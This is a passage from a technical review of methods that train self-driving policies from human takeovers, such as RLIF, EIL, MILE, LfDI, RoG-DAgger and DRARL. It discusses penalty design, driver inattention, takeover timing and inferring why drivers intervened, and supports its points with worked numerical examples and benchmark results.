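to the reward of each step from s to s′ without changing which policy is best. Wu and colleagues set Φ to −10/γ in unacceptable states and to 0 in all others. A step from an acceptable state into an unacceptable one then adds γ · (−10/γ) − 0 = −10, which is exactly the takeover penalty. A step between two acceptable states adds 0.

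The proof leaves out the step back to an acceptable state. According to the formula, this step should add 10/γ, or about 10.5 points at the experiments' discount factor of 0.95. Discounted by one step, that is exactly 10 points, which cancels the penalty. The algorithm never adds these points, so the penalty can change the best policy after all. Suppose a prompt left turn is worth 10 points and waiting for an empty road is worth 6, but the driver considers the prompt turn unacceptable. The penalty reduces the value of the prompt turn to 0, so the policy waits.

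The driver may well prefer that the penalty changes which policy is best. RLIF even requires this, because it has no other reward. Without the penalty all policies are equally good, so a penalty that didn't change which ones are best would be useless.

The condition that drivers always take over when they should is also unrealistic. Suppose a driver catches nine out of ten sudden swerves but only two out of ten slow drifts towards the next lane. If both are equally unacceptable, they should carry the same penalty, but at 10 points per takeover, the average penalty is 9 points for a swerve and 2 for a drift. Training then discourages swerving much more strongly than drifting.

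Wu and colleagues concede that their assumption is hard to maintain in practice. Judgment varies from person to person and with each person's mental and physical condition, and the states in the study's experiments are images that humans cannot classify precisely.

Wu and colleagues also ran a test in CARLA that supports relying on the timing of takeovers. A program trained on human driving supplied the corrections for an unprotected left turn and for congested highway traffic. They replaced a third of these corrections with random actions but kept the same conditions for takeovers. An algorithm that penalized takeovers and also copied the corrections produced a policy that drove 2.1% less far on average before the test ended than it did with good corrections. An algorithm that penalized takeovers without copying the corrections produced a policy that drove 3.6% further.

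These differences are small, both algorithms also had a hand-written reward, and the second algorithm learned more slowly. Still, bad corrections did less harm when the learner did not copy them, as one would expect.

### Reading silence as "good enough"

Most of the time, the driver does not take over. RLIF gives these steps a reward of 0 and relies on the Q-values to distinguish good driving from bad. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats the driver's decision not to take over as a signal too. Its method, EIL, assumes that the driver considers some situations and actions "good enough", doesn't interfere with them, and takes over as soon as the policy leaves this region.

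EIL estimates a cost for each action, where higher is worse, and compares it with a threshold B:

- If no takeover follows soon after a step, its cost should be at most B.
- In the last steps before a takeover, the cost should be above B.
- During a correction, the human's action should cost less than any alternative.

With B = 0, as in the experiments, an accepted step with an estimated cost of 0.3 produces a loss of 0.3, and the learner lowers the estimate. If the estimated cost is already −0.2, the loss is 0 and the estimate stays the same. A driver's decision not to take over therefore marks an action as acceptable without ranking it above other acceptable actions. This is more cautious than training the policy to copy its own ordinary driving.

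Spencer and colleagues use a counterexample to explain why a learner should not simply discard these steps, as HG-DAgger does. In driving terms, suppose a policy always heads for the same obstacle and the human always steers around it. Under HG-DAgger, a policy that has learned the evasive maneuver perfectly has zero loss, even if it still drives towards the obstacle and needs a takeover every time.

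Spencer and colleagues compared HG-DAgger and EIL on a physical one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn indoors. HG-DAgger needed 223 steps of human control to learn to avoid collisions, and EIL needed 311. However, HG-DAgger's final policy steered about 60% more jerkily. They attribute this to HG-DAgger's dataset, which consisted mostly of abrupt recoveries, while EIL also learned from the smooth driving in between. HACO's policies had a similar problem with braking.

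The benefit depends on the supervisor consistently taking over at the right threshold. In simulation, a very passive supervisor intervened so rarely that the policy failed to learn. In a racing game, Spencer and colleagues used a simulated supervisor that often rated similar-looking situations very differently, so some bad states counted as good and some good ones as bad. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving, which Spencer and colleagues consider a good indication of how a novice supervisor might affect the policy. The car in this game had a constant low acceleration and no brakes, so it could not learn to stand still.

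### Modeling the decision to take over

People may also stay silent because taking over is too much trouble. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, put this into a formula. They assume that the human cannot see the robot's next action and has to rely on a mental model of what the robot usually does. The human then weighs their own action against the one they expect:

P(takeover) = N(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c)

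Here a_h is the action the human would take, a_r is the action the human expects from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is below x, so it rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If a robot arm moves quickly towards a glass jar, the difference between the two values is large. If the jar is plastic, the difference is smaller and a takeover is less likely.

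Suppose the human's action is worth 2 points more than the expected one. The probability of a takeover is N(1), or 84%, when c = 1, but falls to N(−1), or 16%, when c = 3. If taking over requires a lot of effort (high c), the fact that the human didn't take over is only weak evidence of good driving.

MILE trains two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for the human's mental model. It adjusts both until the formula predicts when the human took over, and also trains the policy to copy the corrections. In an experiment with a real robot arm and a human supervisor, the policy succeeded at inserting a block 80% of the time after four rounds of three attempts each. Korkmaz and Bıyık also tested RLIF in simulation with a similarly small number of takeovers, and its results were unreliable. They suspect it had too little data, so RLIF's tolerance of bad corrections may make it learn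 more slowly.

In a study with ten participants, the formula predicted takeovers better than a plain neural network did. But Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume the human's mental model is accurate. The formula also depends only on the current moment, so it cannot represent someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers.

For driving, the formula also lacks a term for inattention. A driver looking at a phone isn't comparing actions. But because c is a fixed number, under the formula a driver's not taking over can only mean that the human's action differed little from the expected one. The learner therefore counts the policy's driving as good.

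### How closely drivers watch

Taking over requires more effort in some real cars than in others. Some driver-assistance systems switch off as soon as the driver steers, while others allow small adjustments. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organization, surveyed drivers with each type of system. Its *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers whose cars allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The lead researcher suggests that drivers may be less willing to intervene if they then have to reactivate the system. The survey recorded stated intentions rather than observed behavior.

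Attention declines when people watch for rare events. Psychologists have studied this "vigilance decrement" since experiments with radar operators in the 1940s. *Underload on the Road* explains that performance drops mainly during the first 15 minutes and then levels off. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which people detected 15% fewer targets within 30 minutes of a monotonous task, although the task was not driving.

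Drivers in simulators show a similar pattern. *Operators fail to find, correct automated vehicle mistakes* (Electronics360, 2019) describes a study by researchers from Rice University and Texas Tech University, who observed 60 drivers in a simulated, partly automated car. The drivers often failed to notice hazards that the automation had missed, and this got worse over time. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an Australian study in which people who used automated driving recognized hazards more slowly than people who drove themselves. They also overestimated their awareness of the situation, so asking drivers whether they were paying attention would not solve the problem.

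Evidence also comes from public roads. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial in which volunteers drove a Volvo for four weeks. Later in the trial, they were more likely to take their eyes or hands off the driving task when the car was steering and controlling its speed than when they drove manually. The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (2024) reports that US accident investigators have blamed this kind of complacency for a number of crashes.

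Some drivers do catch errors, however. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) studied how people responded when automated steering failed without warning. All the drivers with their hands on the wheel acted before the car crossed the lane boundary, and on average they began to steer in less than half the time hands-off drivers took.

A learner would need an estimate of the share of the policy's errors that drivers don't correct. In a simulator, researchers stage the hazards, so they can count the ones a driver misses, but logs from ordinary roads don't provide that count.

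### What a missed takeover teaches

Suppose the policy drifts towards a cyclist for three seconds while the driver is looking at the navigation screen, and then the cyclist turns off the road. At ten steps per second, this produces 30 steps of bad driving without a takeover.

RLIF gives each of these steps a reward of 0, the same as for perfect driving. EIL labels them good enough and lowers their estimated cost if it was above the threshold. MILE infers that the driver saw little reason to step in. HG-DAgger discards them, so it learns nothing from them. A method that learns more from the absence of a takeover is therefore more easily misled by inattentive drivers.

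When the car hits the cyclist, RLIF assigns a penalty only if the driver takes over. The hand-written reward that Wu and colleagues use subtracts 10 points whether or not the driver takes over, but it doesn't help with errors that cause no harm.

The experiments with RLIF included missed takeovers, but these were brief and random. The simulated supervisor missed 5% of the steps at which a takeover was due, independently at each step. The probability of overlooking an error for three steps in a row was therefore 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, whereas a distracted driver can easily overlook all 30 steps. RLIF performed well despite the random lapses, but the experiments did not test it with a driver who looks away for several seconds.

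Such lapses may also become more common as the policy improves. In the pen task, takeovers became rarer during training, as they should. In a car, rarer errors make the supervising driver's task more monotonous, and *Underload on the Road* lists rare targets among the conditions in which vigilance declines. Fewer takeovers can therefore mean that the policy is driving better, that the driver is paying less attention, or both, and RLIF's reward is the same in each case. The remaining errors are likely to be those that drivers find hardest to notice, such as a slow drift on a quiet road.

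## Takeovers that come too late or too early

A car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) towards a pedestrian who is standing in the road 40 metres ahead, and the driving policy doesn't react. To stop exactly at the pedestrian, the car has to decelerate at v² / 2d, where v is its speed and d is the distance left. This figure rises quickly while the supervising driver hesitates:

| Braking starts after | Distance left | Deceleration needed |
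|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 2.4 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 19.2 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| 2 s | 12.2 m | 7.9 m/s² |

Suppose the driver takes over after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5.0 m/s². This prevents the collision, but a policy that imitates the log learns to continue at full speed and then brake hard. If it reacts half a second later than the driver, it must brake at 7.9 m/s², which is close to full emergency braking.

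Moving every correction earlier by a fixed amount doesn't solve the timing problem. If a developer moves the same braking earlier by the full 1.5 seconds, the car stops about 21 metres short of the pedestrian because it still brakes just as hard. The log contains no example of the gentle braking that would have been enough. If the driver braked at once, no shift is needed. If the correction was a swerve, a shift of 1.5 seconds moves it 21 metres back along the road, where there may be a curb. Starting the training at the moment of the takeover doesn't solve the problem either, and brought almost no gain in an experiment that the next section describes.

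### How late drivers are

Drivers respond fastest when the car alerts them. According to *Autonomous Vehicles*, test drivers for Google and Mercedes-Benz needed an average of 0.83 and 0.84 seconds to take control after an alert, across 652 system failures. These averages don't include the time a driver needs to notice a problem without an alert. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* gives a longer average of 2.72 seconds after a takeover request. In its own tests with two real cars, the request came only about half a second before the car left its lane.

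When an error comes without warning, drivers supervising automation respond more slowly than those driving manually. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes an experiment in which a crosswind pushed the car towards the oncoming lane. Supervising drivers began to steer after 1.27 seconds on average, compared with 0.69 seconds for manual drivers. In another experiment, the automation failed to respond to a braking vehicle ahead, and supervising drivers braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than manual drivers.

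The delay also depends on how urgent the error is. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, made a simulated car drift off a bend at different rates without any alert. Their results give an average delay of roughly

delay = 0.64 · T − 0.33 seconds

where T is the time from the start of the error until the car would leave the road if nobody acted. The delay is about 1.6 seconds when T is 3 seconds, and about 3.5 seconds when T is 6. Drivers therefore use up most of any extra time they have.

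Knowing who was driving would not be enough to correct for this, because Mole and colleagues attribute about 61% of the variability in their predictions to variation in the same person's responses and only 35% to differences between people. Every trial also contained an error, so the participants were expecting one, and drivers on a quiet road are probably slower to take over. In 2.5% of trials, participants took over before the error had begun.

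Road logs rarely show when an error began, and even the moment of the takeover can be unclear. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* reviewed 6,206 takeovers that occurred while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. The last moments of the pre-takeover window can therefore include some of the human's driving.

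The danger often grows after the takeover, too. The study measured time-to-collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, in 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in on that vehicle. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

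This means that a developer can't treat everything before a takeover as dangerous and everything after it as safe. The drivers didn't necessarily respond badly. In the pedestrian example, the time-to-collision falls from 1.4 seconds when the driver starts to brake to 0.9 seconds one second later, even though the braking is just enough to avoid a collision.

### What delay does to the learned policy

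*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) tested how delay affects HG-DAgger, which trains only on the corrections. A simulated supervisor let a small, medium or large amount of error build up before it took over from a simulated humanoid robot. The datasets for the three delays were the same size. The policy earned an average reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. Runs also failed about three times as often with long delays as with short ones. The same simulated supervisor supplied all the corrections, so its skill can't explain the difference.

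Zhu and colleagues also used human supervisors in a simple driving simulator, where delays arose naturally. Sometimes the supervisor didn't react in time. Other times the supervisor saw a small mistake and may have waited to see whether the car would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash.

Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), uses the supervisor's own estimate of the delay:

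1. The supervisor rates each takeover from 1 (the policy had made a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash had already happened or was unavoidable).
2. The learner compares short stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a takeover should have a higher total cost than one that did not, provided that the supervisor was at least as tolerant of errors in the first.
3. From many such comparisons, the learner estimates the cost of each individual action.
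4. The policy learns to copy the corrections and to avoid costly actions, including in states where no human was in control.

The third step helps because a long stretch before a late takeover usually contains both good and bad driving. If a harmless action from that stretch also appears in many stretches without a takeover, its estimated cost stays low.

On a simulated highway, 34% of the LfDI policy's drives ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 100% for EIL. EIL, described in the previous section, treats driving without a takeover as good enough, so when a takeover comes late, it can count the driving that led to the danger as good enough too. LfDI's advantage over HG-DAgger was smaller at a roundabout (24% against 36%) and smaller still at an intersection (40% against 45%).

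The highway comparison somewhat favors LfDI because it also learned from drives without a supervisor. Without those drives, its failure rate was 50%. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisor's ratings with the delay they had asked the supervisor to aim for, the failure rate rose to 58%. The method therefore benefits from accurate ratings, which ordinary drivers may not be willing to provide after every takeover.

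### Repairing the timing in road logs

Ren and colleagues tried to correct the timing of their 11,162 road takeovers without asking drivers anything. They assumed that some of the takeovers were late and others unneeded. Instead of choosing one shift for all of them, they trained a neural network, the scorer, to choose among many possible paths:

1. For each moment, they assemble 134 candidate paths, each covering six seconds. Five are the recorded path moved forward by 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 seconds. The others are the recorded path itself, the deployed policy's 32 plans and three randomly altered versions of each plan.
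2. They discard a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s, or its heading by more than 30 degrees. A random variation of the recorded path takes its place.
3. The scorer gives each candidate a score, based on the camera and lidar data.
4. In the six seconds before a takeover, the highest-scoring candidate replaces the recorded path as the training target, but only if its score is more than 0.1 higher. All other targets stay as they were.
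5. They retrain the part of the driving policy that plans and selects paths.

In the pedestrian example, one second before the takeover, a shift of 2.5 seconds would give the car a path that starts 1.5 seconds into the braking, at 6.3 m/s. The car is still travelling at 13.9 m/s, so step 2 removes this path. The check misses some problems, including shifted paths in the study's illustrations that leave the drivable area. In such cases, the deployed policy's plans provide alternatives.

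#### How the scorer learns

The scorer learns from two losses. The first favors the candidate closest to the path that the car actually took, but this loss counts only a tenth as much in the six seconds before a takeover as elsewhere. The second applies only in those six seconds and lowers the score of the recorded path relative to the others:

loss = log(1 + exp(s_recorded − s_others))

Here s_others is a kind of average of the other candidates' scores. If s_others is 1, lowering the recorded path's score from 2 to 0 reduces the loss from 1.31 to 0.31.

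This loss treats a path that led to a takeover as suspect without assuming that any particular alternative was better, which is sensible because the car never drove the alternatives. But the scorer then has to learn what good driving looks like mainly from other parts of the logs. In a test on expert driving without takeovers, the scorer's choice was on average 1.56 metres from the expert's path, while the best available candidate was 0.33 metres away.

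#### Results by type of scene

Ren and colleagues ran a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions change what it meets next, in scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The deployed policy succeeded in 70.87% of scenes, direct imitation of the recorded paths in 75.30%, and the full method in 81.60%. Converted into numbers of scenes, the results are as follows:

| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed policy | Direct imitation | Full method |
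|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Bypassing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 | 442 | 479 |

Direct imitation did worse than the deployed policy in two types of scene. It failed in five more of the 245 cut-in scenes and one more of the 49 bypass scenes. One would expect this if imitation had taught the policy to brake late when another car cuts in, but the evidence is very weak. Even if imitation caused five new failures in cut-in scenes and fixed none, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about 6% of the time. If it also fixed some, chance is an even more plausible explanation.

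Direct imitation improved the policy overall, so late corrections are still useful training data. The full method's lead of 37 scenes over direct imitation is much harder to explain by chance.

#### Which parts of the method matter

Ren and colleagues also trained a scorer on pairs in which the recorded takeover path was always the preferred example. With this scorer, the policy succeeded in 76.31% of scenes, compared with 81.39% for the full method on the same scenes. This is the study's most direct evidence that treating takeover paths as correct is harmful.

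The method did worse when it replaced more targets. The full version replaced about 34% of them in the six seconds before a takeover. Without the six-second limit and the minimum difference of 0.1, the share rose to 78% and success fell to 79.36%.

Success rose with the range of shifts, from 75.25% with only the 0.5-second shift to 75.93% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds and 81.48% with all five. This suggests that many useful corrections began about two seconds or more before the driver's own. However, success fell by almost three percentage points when each plan had five random variations instead of three, so some of the full method's lead may come from settings that happened to suit these scenes.

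#### What the replayed traffic leaves out

In the reconstructed scenes, the policy's car can move freely and the cameras show the view from its new position, but the surrounding traffic follows its recorded path and does not react to the car. If the car brakes earlier than in the recording, a vehicle behind it won't slow down and could hit it. An oncoming driver won't give way either, which matters in the bypass and left-turn scenes.

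The listed checks cover collisions with road users, obstacles and curbs, and whether the policy's output is valid, but not comfort or unnecessary braking. A policy that stopped 21 metres short of every pedestrian could pass them. In one pedestrian scene, the deployed policy braked at only about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained policy braked earlier and harder, at up to 3.8 m/s², and avoided the collision. The study doesn't show how often the retrained policy also brakes unnecessarily.

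### Labels for the seconds before a takeover

*TakeAD*, *RoG-DAgger* and TakeVLA, a method by Gao and colleagues, all use PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver, as the simulated supervisor in CARLA. The simulator gives PDM-Lite the exact positions of all road users. *RoG-DAgger* uses a modified version of PDM-Lite. The three methods differ in what they teach the policy about the time before a takeover.

*TakeAD* uses only what happens after a takeover begins. A program takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs too much from the policy's. The policy first imitates these two seconds and then learns to prefer the program's action to its own most likely one. Imitation alone raised the share of successful routes from 25.4% to 29.8%, the preference stage alone raised it to 33.2%, and both together raised it to 34.9%. The preference stage inspired the paired training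 that worked worse in Ren and colleagues' study. It always favors the action taken during a takeover, but this is less of a problem in *TakeAD* because the developers discarded cases in which the program drove badly.

TakeVLA also trains on the last second before the takeover. Its policy produces a short sentence about what to do and then a path that depends on this sentence. No correction is recorded during that second, so Gao and colleagues supply only a sentence, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. In the first round of training, adding these sentences raised the average time-to-collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds, but the share of successful routes hardly changed (from 68.0% to 68.4%).

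In a further stage, the policy practices in two-second reconstructions of takeover scenes and loses reward for colliding or moving away from the program's path. This stage raised the average time-to-collision to 8.16 seconds, although the other road users in the reconstructions again follow recorded paths.

A warning doesn't specify how hard to brake or where to steer. *RoG-DAgger*, from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD and the Technical University of Berlin, aims to provide a path and speed for each moment before a takeover. It first tests whether the program PDM-Lite can supply them. The policy drives until it crashes, and PDM-Lite then computes its own action for each moment of the final seconds before the crash. A simple motion model predicts the result.

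In the last second before the crash, 44.9% of PDM-Lite's labels still led to a predicted collision, compared with 28.5% over the last two seconds. Even a supervisor with perfect information can therefore give labels that don't prevent a crash. This is partly because PDM-Lite responds to danger mainly by braking along its planned path, even when the car would also have to steer to avoid a collision.

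The developers therefore allowed the program to move its path sideways by up to three metres and, at junctions, to slow down without stopping. They also had it consider only road users that the policy's camera could see, so that the policy wouldn't have to learn to react to cars it couldn't see. The share of plans that led to a predicted collision fell to 30.5% for the last second before the crash and 18.5% for the last two seconds. The program found a safe plan in 95.4% of cases 1.6 to 2.0 seconds before the crash, but in only 58.0% during the last 0.4 seconds.

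### Takeovers that come too early

Taking over too early is also harmful. If a simulated supervisor takes over at the first sign of trouble, the policy never gets into the critical situations it has to learn to handle, and the training data doesn't contain them. This is one form of distribution shift, which a later section covers in general.

*RoG-DAgger* therefore uses a test of whether the collision is still avoidable:

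1. PDM-Lite predicts a collision and calls for emergency braking.
2. The motion model checks whether full braking on the current path would be enough. If so, the policy stays in control.
3. If not, the program looks for a combination of path and speed that avoids the collision. If it finds one and the predicted collision is less than a second away, it takes over.
4. If the collision is 1 to 1.5 seconds away, the program takes over only after finding a solution in two of four consecutive frames.
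5. If it finds no solution and less than a second remains, it brakes as hard as possible.

Suppose the car in the pedestrian example can brake at 8 m/s². Full braking can then prevent a collision until the car is about 12 metres from the pedestrian, so the policy stays in control for two seconds. Waiting this long to take over would be a terrible rule for a human supervisor on a real road, but in a simulator it shows how the policy behaves in a critical situation while there is still time to demonstrate a way out.

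On their own, these late demonstrations would teach the policy to react late. The developers therefore collect separate data by letting the policy drive until it crashes or breaks a traffic rule. They then label the two seconds before the failure with the path and speed recomputed by the program. Outside junctions, the program still brakes fully for a predicted collision, so these labels teach the policy to brake earlier but not more gently.

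To compare this test with the takeover rules of *TakeAD* and TakeVLA, the developers recorded when each rule would have triggered a takeover, without letting it change the drive. They looked at 276 drives that ended in a collision and 699 that did not, and treated the last two seconds before a collision as the right time:

| Takeover rule | In the last 2 s | Earlier | Never | Triggered without a collision |
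|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering differs from the program's | 39 | 235 | 2 | 618 of 699 |
| Policy doesn't brake when the program would | 14 | 259 | 3 | 660 of 699 |
| Collision within 1 s at constant speed | 138 | 133 | 5 | 416 of 699 |
| Collision-avoidance test | 180 | 40 | 56 | 204 of 699 |

The first two rules mostly detect that the policy drives differently from the program, which is often harmless. The new test triggered far fewer unneeded takeovers, but it also missed 56 of the 276 collisions. The comparison somewhat favors the new test because it was designed to trigger late. In the pedestrian example, a calm driver would start braking 2.9 seconds before impact, which the table would count as too early.

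The developers also varied the timing of their own takeovers. When the program waited another 0.3 seconds, the share of takeovers followed by a collision with the road user in question rose from 11.1% to 28.0%. Taking over up to 0.3 seconds earlier brought no clear improvement.

### Benchmark gains

All three methods were tested on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes. The driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for violations. A route counts as successful if the car finishes in time without any violation.

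| Method | Label before the takeover | Driving score, before and after training | Successful routes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TakeAD* | None | 61.8 → 71.4 | 25.4% → 40.8% |
| TakeVLA (Gao and colleagues) | Warning in words | 84.8 → 89.7 | 64.8% → 73.7% |
| *RoG-DAgger* | Path and speed | 86.0 → 90.1 | 65.2% → 73.3% |

The gains do not show which kind of label is best, because *TakeAD* started with a much weaker policy that had more room to improve, and the other two reached almost the same result.

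*RoG-DAgger* offers a fairer comparison, combining TakeVLA's takeover rules with its own training procedure and leaving out the practice in reconstructed scenes. Both versions started from the same policy. TakeVLA's rules produced about three times as much data but a lower share of successful routes, 67.4% against 73.3%. Using the modified program as the supervisor did not improve results under TakeVLA's rules, which suggests that the timing of the takeovers was part of the problem.

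The labels before the takeover also contributed. Without them, *RoG-DAgger*'s success rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, and extra training steps did not close the gap. Leaving out the drives with the collision-avoidance test lowered the success rate by 7.7 points. Reducing the complete dataset to the same size lowered it by only 1.5 points, so the amount of data doesn't explain the larger drop.

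The improvement carried over to harder tests. On Longest6 v2, whose routes are about ten times as long, the driving score was 45, compared with 22 for the published version of the original policy, SimLingo. In unfamiliar situations on the Fail2Drive benchmark, the success rate was 63%, compared with 55% for SimLingo. These tests also run in CARLA, and the method needs a simulator in which it can let the policy crash. Developers who have only road logs can't choose when the driver takes over.

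## Working out why the driver took over

Suppose a car is passing a parked van when the supervising driver brakes. The log records the braking but not the reason for it. The driver may have wanted to stop at a bakery, in which case the driving policy made no error. Or the driver may have braked because the policy had ignored a cyclist two seconds earlier, and a learner that attributes the braking to the van picks the wrong moment and the wrong object. Even if the driver braked because a child was standing behind the van, the learner may learn to brake for hazard lights instead. That rule fits the recording, but it won't make the car brake for a child who steps out from behind a hedge.

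### Takeovers that no error called for

The most detailed record of drivers' reasons comes from Porsche. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, analyzed the commutes of 17 employees who used an assistance system for a week and gave the reason for each takeover aloud. The system controls only the car's speed and is not a learned policy. Over 4,334 km, the drivers stepped in 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes. This count includes changes to the set speed. The shares below give each driver equal weight:

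| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% |
| Traffic situation outside the system's scope | 27.7% |
| Wrong sensor or map data | 12.3% |
| Accidental | 2.3% |
| Unknown or other | 3.7% |

These shares would be different for a learned policy meant to handle whole trips. Taking over to brake for a red light counts as "outside the system's scope" here, but for such a policy it would suggest a serious error. Robotaxi safety drivers also have less reason to act on personal taste than commuters on their own route. Zhou and colleagues, who developed DRARL, write that most takeovers stem from policy failures.

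Preferences make poor training data for a shared policy. The most common preference concerned speed on straight roads, and in about 85% of these cases the driver went above the legal limit. Preferences also varied widely between drivers. Six of the 17 drivers made more than 80% of the takeovers to slow down later before a lower speed limit. A policy trained on everyone's takeovers would apply a few drivers' habits to all the others.

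Many takeovers happen because the driver wants to do something else. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, 9,863 of 16,446 takeovers, or 60%, came with a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light or sign. Takeovers are hard to sort, though. When members of the research team labeled 325 clips a second time without seeing the first labels, the two sets of labels matched in only 79.4% of cases. The team had video and vehicle signals, and only had to name the kind of maneuver, not judge whether the system had made a mistake.

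Ren and colleagues point out that a learner can unlearn something it did well by imitating an unneeded takeover. Every stop at the bakery adds an example of braking beside a parked van. A penalty for takeovers can also make waiting behind the van the better choice. The car becomes more cautious even though nothing dangerous happened.

Developers can still use these takeovers. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, use them to adjust the speed for one driver at one place. The place matters because drivers tend to step in at particular curves and not at similar ones. The system extends the driver's correction backwards to allow for a late reaction, then averages the driver's speed with its own. If the system drove at 50 km/h and the driver accelerated to 60, the target for the next trip is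 about 55.

In a simulator study with 43 participants, drivers were more satisfied with the adaptive system and took over less often. The method first has to separate voluntary takeovers from necessary ones. Earlier work had done this with neural networks, but this study didn't test that step because the simulated route contained only situations the system could handle.

Asking drivers is the most direct way to sort takeovers, but it takes effort even with willing participants. The 2024 Porsche study began with 26 people and lost nine, partly because of poor annotations.

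### How DRARL looks for a cause

DRARL, short for "disengagement-reason-augmented reinforcement learning", tries to find the cause without asking anyone. Zhou and colleagues start from the observation that policies trained by reinforcement learning do well in familiar situations and often fail in unfamiliar ones. They therefore search the recording for a movement by another road user that the policy had rarely met before:

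1. Train a prediction model on the policy's own driving history. From the recent movements of everyone in the scene, it generates possible positions for each road user one second later.
2. For each road user in the takeover recording, generate 1,000 such positions and fit a probability distribution to them.
3. Compare the distribution with the road user's actual position. If its probability is below 0.01%, the movement counts as out of distribution, meaning that it doesn't resemble the policy's past experience.
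4. Search back from the takeover to the start of the recording. A road user's first improbable movement marks the start of the cause, and the takeover marks its end.
5. If nobody moved improbably, classify the takeover as casual and discard it.
6. Otherwise, rebuild the scene in a simulator and train the policy there.

In one case, a pedestrian approaching a junction was expected, based on the policy's history, to let the car pass. The pedestrian sped up instead, and the cause of the takeover begins at that moment. In another scene with several parked and moving vehicles, the method picked out the one car that unexpectedly left its lane to overtake.

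The simulator randomly chooses between two versions of the training scene. In one, the pedestrian follows the recorded path only until the cause begins. A behavior model with some random variation then controls the pedestrian and reacts to the car, so the pedestrian usually doesn't suddenly speed up. In the other, the pedestrian speeds up as recorded, and the behavior model takes control afterwards. Road users who didn't contribute to the cause always follow their recorded paths.

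Mixing the two versions is meant to prevent over-caution. If the pedestrian sped up every time, the policy could avoid collisions by stopping for every pedestrian. With both versions, stopping every time lowers the policy's reward, because the reward function gives credit for speed and progress as well as for avoiding collisions.

DRARL uses the takeover only to find where to look for a problem. It judges responses by the reward function and never copies what the driver did. A clumsy correction therefore does no harm, and a late one does little harm as long as the recording goes back far enough.

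### Results in reconstructed scenes

Zhou and colleagues analyzed 2,843 takeovers from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou and sorted the critical ones into four classes. They recreated two of these classes in CARLA, with 100 cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across the road and 100 in which a car overtakes and cuts back in sharply. The policy trained on fewer than 5% of the cases of each type.

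The tests also included milder versions, in which the pedestrian sped up only slightly or the other car moved sideways without leaving its lane. These reveal policies that have become too cautious. A test run could end in a collision, with the car stuck, or with a successful pass:

| Training method | Crossing: collision | Crossing: stuck | Cut-in: collision | Cut-in: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
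| Replay of the recorded scene | 45% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| Randomly chosen start of the cause | 12% | 39% | 35% | 15% |
| DRARL | 0% | 18% | 6% | 13% |

Training on replayed logs left the policy unprepared for small changes in the scene. When the cause of the takeover was chosen at random, the car had fewer collisions but often didn't get through the scene. In the crossing scenes, it passed 49% of the tests, compared with 55% after plain replay.

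DRARL passed 82% of the crossing tests and 81% of the cut-in tests. In the cut-in tests, nearly all of its improvement over the car trained with a random cause came from fewer collisions. DRARL's car got stuck almost as often, so the method did little to reduce over-caution in those tests.

Zhou and colleagues also tried four fixed starting moments. When the simulated scene began at the takeover, the policy hardly improved, because it had usually already made its mistake. The earliest starting moment wasn't the best either, and none of the four worked as well as the moment DRARL selected. This comparison supports searching for the cause more strongly than the one with plain replay does, because only the starting moment differed.

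All of this took place in a simulator that used the same behavior models for other road users as the original policy's training. Ren and colleagues caution that the difference between simulation and real traffic can limit how much of such an improvement carries over to the road.

### Odd movements that don't matter, and errors without one

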